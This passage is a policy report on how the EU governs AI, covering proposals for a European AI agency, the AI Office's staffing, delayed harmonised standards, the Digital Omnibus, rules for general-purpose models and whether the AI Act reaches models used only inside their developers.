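Calderaro and Blumfelde (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and EU security*, had already questioned the EU's prospects. They divided AI into algorithms, data mining and computing capacity, and asked what tools the EU had to gain sovereignty in each. They concluded that it had few beyond regulation, because it lacked a leading AI industry and a coherent defence strategy. The objection is particularly strong in security, their subject, because the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

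One reply is that the EU doesn't need to make everything itself. Brookings (2026) finds control of the whole AI supply chain "structurally infeasible for almost any country", because a few suppliers dominate important stages, from minerals and energy to chips and models. The United States depends on some of these suppliers too. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, including those American AI companies buy from Nvidia. In principle, Europe could discourage its partners from cutting off its supplies by controlling something they can't replace.

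Brookings' *Making the case for a third AI technology stack* is more ambitious and proposes that Europe lead the development of a full alternative to American and Chinese technology, with transparency and accountability as selling points. This would combine the two meanings of a third way, but Europe would have to catch up in nearly every area where it has fallen behind.

Relying on ASML would be cheaper, but the company gives Europe less power than its monopoly suggests. Its machines contain American parts, so Washington has a say in where they go, and the Netherlands has already restricted sales to China under American pressure. The Dutch government, not the Commission, issues the export licences. If it stopped deliveries to the factories that make Nvidia's chips, European data centres would run short of those chips too. That makes the threat hard to use in an ordinary dispute, and ASML's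 position did not stop Washington from issuing its order in June 2026.

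## What did Stix propose for the future, and what has happened since?

The AI-generated summary of Stix's chapter lists large joint projects, EU agencies and standardisation as topics for the future. The EU has since acted on all three, though often later or on a smaller scale than supporters wanted. It has also had to deal with general-purpose AI models, which the 2021 proposal had no rules for.

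### A CERN for AI

The usual model for a large joint project is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund together. *CERN for AI*, a proposal from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that AI needs a similar project because competing in large general-purpose models costs more than any single European government or company can invest. Von der Leyen promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources, "similar to the approach taken with CERN". The Commission then announced RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe) as a way of creating the council.

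The Centre for Future Generations thinks that RAISE could become the research hub of a CERN for AI if the Commission designs it well. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* finds no "CERN model" in any of the Commission's initiatives. It cites Cairne, a confederation of European AI laboratories, which attributes CERN's success to the stable funding its international treaty provides and to its independence from industry and from any single government or organisation. An initiative run by the Commission doesn't meet these conditions. But a treaty takes years to negotiate, and one on AI may be harder to agree on than one on particle physics, because the members would have to decide who could use and sell the resulting models.

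### How to design an AI institution

Stix wrote much more about agencies in *Foundations for the Future*, which came out in September 2021, two months after the chapter's preprint. It uses a possible European AI agency as its worked example. Stix compares designs without recommending one, but considers it "not unlikely" that such an agency will be on the horizon within ten years.

The paper covers what a new institution would be for, which countries would belong to it, and what staff and equipment it would have. It describes four roles the institution could play, alone or in combination.

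| Role | What it does | Stix's example for the EU | Closest equivalent today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Helps members share information and act consistently | Connect the national bodies that apply the AI Act | European AI Board, with one representative per member state |
| Analyser | Collects data and looks for gaps | Track AI progress and find bottlenecks in the checking of high-risk systems | Scientific panel; the Commission's Joint Research Centre |
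| Developer | Turns findings into policy proposals | Propose additions to the list of high-risk uses | The Commission |
| Investigator | Checks whether organisations follow the rules | Make sure that all certifiers are equally strict | AI Office for general-purpose models; mostly national authorities for other AI |

Even a coordinator has some power, because its first members set its direction and those with the most resources can dominate the group's agreements. An analyser may reach conclusions that suit the body requesting a study if that body also supplies the information. Stix wanted a developer to be more independent than the Commission, which had itself supported the ethics guidelines, studied the risks and written the proposal. An investigator's usefulness depends on whether it can demand a company's internal documents or must rely on what the company publishes.

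Membership is the simplest question for an EU agency because all 27 member states would belong. However, Stix expected a group that large to react slowly in an emergency.

In hindsight, the most useful part of the paper is about staff and equipment. Stix argues that a regulator needs enough computing power and expertise to run its own tests. Otherwise it has to ask companies what is technically possible, and they can shape the rules through their answers. Stix also warns that member governments would expect a share of the jobs for their own citizens, whether or not this produced the right mix of skills. The institution might then need outside experts to fill the gaps.

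### The AI Office

The Commission opened the AI Office in 2024 as part of its own administration, so the EU still has no independent agency of the kind Parliament had requested. Pavlidis, in *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency*, reconsiders whether it needs one. The AI Office investigates companies, coordinates national authorities and helps to write guidance, which makes it a hybrid in Stix's terms. The advantage is that the people who write the guidance also learn how companies respond to it. However, the Commission is also trying to attract AI investment to Europe, which may make it harder for a supervisor inside the Commission to be tough on the companies that would invest.

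Stix's warning about staffing was accurate. In September 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the office had more than 125 employees and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. It had attracted some strong researchers, including some from Google and the UK's AI Security Institute. But it had not found a head for its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed the previous December.

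Pay was part of the problem. Recent advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, with very low taxes, while leading AI companies often paid technical staff millions. Recruitment also took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The office could hire only EU citizens and was under pressure to balance nationalities, much as Stix had expected. The British institute had about 250 staff, around 90 of them technical, even though it had no AI law to enforce. It accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical roles and can pay more than the usual civil service rates. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that the AI Office's safety and compliance units needed at least 200 people between them.

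The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel with places for 60 independent experts. The panel advises the AI Office on general-purpose models and can send it a formal alert if it suspects a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. This is close to the outside network Stix suggested, and it gives the office access to specialists who would not move to Brussels for a civil servant's salary. But Stix added that an institution's own staff must know enough to ask outside experts the right questions, so the panel can't make up for vacancies in the safety unit.

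### Why the standards came late

The AI Act describes many of its duties in general terms. It requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, but a company that sells exam-grading software needs to know what counts as an error, whose exams to test it on and how to compare results between groups of pupils. Harmonised standards are supposed to answer such questions, in roughly the following way:

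1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on particular requirements, such as accuracy or risk management.
2. Experts from companies, universities and other organisations write drafts, and national standards bodies comment and vote on them.
3. The Commission checks the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. The law then presumes that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers. A company can use another method, but has to show for itself that the method is good enough.

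The Commission made its request in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a new one in August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

The delay is partly because the experts started more than a year before the law was final. They also had less to build on than their colleagues who work on lifts or toys, because there was no agreed way to measure whether a system treats people fairly. Technical specialists found the Act's emphasis on fundamental rights confusing. Academics and civil society groups struggled to find time and money for the meetings, while large companies could send whole teams.

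The first standard to appear is about quality management, probably because other industries have had standards for how a company organises its work since the 1980s. Accuracy and bias are harder to standardise, and a company with excellent procedures can still sell a system that discriminates.

Hennessy and Mügge (2026), in *European standardization in flux*, find that the EU "by its own admission" intervened in exceptional ways while the standards were being drafted, with the Commission taking part in working group discussions, particularly on fundamental rights. They link the EU's changing relationship with the standards bodies partly to AI's growing geopolitical and economic importance.

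The participation of public officials partly answers Smuha and Yeung's objection that the Act leaves engineers to decide questions about rights. But it also weakens the Commission's position as a neutral judge, because the Commission has to assess standards that its own officials helped to shape. The officials in those meetings are also no more accountable to voters than the engineers are. Lawmakers could have used the Act to settle what fairness means in hiring software, but they didn't.

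### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the standards that would tell companies how to follow them were not ready. Some member states were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Parliament and the Council therefore adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI in mid-2026. It postponed the rules for listed uses, such as hiring and education, to December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI in products that the EU already regulates, such as lifts, from August 2027 to August 2028.

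There is a good case for the delay. Without standards, a small company would have had to guess what level of accuracy was "appropriate", pay for tests on that basis, and perhaps pay again once the standards were published. National authorities would have had no common measure either, so the same product might have passed in one country and failed in another. But the delay also means that job applicants, pupils and others have to wait longer for the Act's protections, although data protection and discrimination law still apply to them.

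Besides changing dates, the Omnibus simplified obligations for smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, an article from a European research project. It also added a ninth prohibited practice, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, so it was not purely deregulatory. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, such as "nudification" apps.

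In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Omnibus did far too little. Raposo says the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the EU only gave itself more time. Other critics worry instead that the EU is weakening its rules. Both sides have a point about the delay, which neither lightens companies' duties nor protects anyone sooner.

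The new dates may still not give companies enough time. Under the original schedule, companies would have had about 15 months between the standards' deadline and the first high-risk rules. To give them the same period before December 2027, the standards bodies would have had to finish by about September 2026, and by then they had not published any of the standards. The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards are missing, but the Commission would face the same difficult questions about measurement. If the remaining standards take another year, companies will have to rush their preparations, and the EU will probably hear calls for a second delay.

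### The rules that the 2021 proposal lacked

The 2021 proposal classified AI mostly by its intended use, which worked poorly for models with many possible uses. A small recruitment firm that built a tool for ranking applicants on top of a large language model would have borne most of the duties, including answering for training data it had never seen. Parliament and the Council therefore added a chapter on general-purpose AI models during the negotiations. Its duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

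Every provider of such a model has to:

- document how it trained and tested the model;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations, but the Commission can designate models below that threshold too. Providers must test these models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and other cyberattacks.

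For the first year the AI Office could not fine anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and order a provider to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model or take it off the EU market. The Commission can fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's highest fines, of up to 7%, are for prohibited practices. These powers match the strong version of Stix's investigator, which has access to internal information and can punish providers. The office has struggled to hire the staff it needs to use these powers well.

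Standards for general-purpose models are even further behind than those for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested any as of October 2026. The Commission refers companies to a voluntary Code of Practice, which 27 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had signed by mid-September 2025. The code explains how to meet the duties, but companies that follow it are not legally presumed to comply, as they would be if they followed a harmonised standard.

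Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe the chapter as a shift from reactive to proactive governance, but question how enforceable and future-proof it is. The duty to look for risks before they cause harm is proactive, though lawmakers wrote much of the chapter in reaction to ChatGPT, which exposed gaps in the proposal.

### AI models that stay inside the company

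In Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues treat internal deployment as a separate governance problem. Internal deployment means using an AI model only inside the company that developed it. Companies often use a model themselves before selling it, and some models may never go on sale. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

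These researchers worry most about AI being used to do AI research. If a company's best model helps design and train the next one, and so on, capabilities could grow very quickly without anyone outside the company knowing. The company's own staff might also lose track of how the newest models work. Pistillo notes that OpenAI aims to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

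Does the AI Act apply to such models? Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) summarises a memorandum on the question, which Matteo Pistillo, not Stix, later developed into a legal commentary. It accepts that the answer is open but argues that the Act mostly does apply. Article 2 of the Act offers four possible routes:

- **Own use:** the Act covers developers that put an AI system "into service" in the EU, which can include making it available to themselves.
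- **The market:** a developer might "place on the market" a system that it uses in its own business in the EU.
- **Users in the EU:** the Act covers organisations that use AI and are located in the EU, which could include a foreign developer's European staff.
- **Output in the EU:** the Act can apply when a system runs abroad but people in the EU use what it produces.

The first route is the strongest, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service explicitly mentions the developer's "own use". The second requires reading "market" to include something that nobody outside the company can buy.

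However, these routes work better for AI systems than for general-purpose models, and the most important duties here apply to models. The Act covers providers that place such models on the market but does not mention putting them into service. To address this gap, Apollo relies on recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Employees normally use a model through a system, such as a coding assistant, so this reading would cover most internal models.

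But recital 97 also supports the opposing view, because it exempts models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Apollo could reply that training next year's product is essential to providing it, while a company could call the same work ordinary research. Recitals also can't create duties that a law's articles don't contain, since they only help to interpret the law. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a company would probably describe an unreleased model that way.

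One of the Act's two further exceptions for research covers AI that a company develops and uses only for scientific research and development. Apollo interprets this narrowly, borrowing a distinction from the EU's chemicals law between small-scale laboratory research and work on products. A model that simulates how a fruit fly moves would be exempt, but one that helps to build a commercial chatbot would not. The distinction is reasonable, but the Act does not define scientific research, and Apollo acknowledges that the Commission could interpret the term more broadly.

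The other exception covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. Apollo thinks this exception ends when a company starts using the system internally. It may be hard to tell when that happens, because engineers often test a model by giving it real work.

Location may be the biggest obstacle, because most of the leading developers are American. A company could keep an unreleased model on servers in California and let only its staff there use it. None of the four routes would then clearly apply, unless a later model sold in Europe counted as the earlier one's "output". The AI Office might first learn about the earlier model from the documents for the later one. California's law SB 53 addresses internal use more directly, requiring large developers to assess and manage the catastrophic risks it poses.
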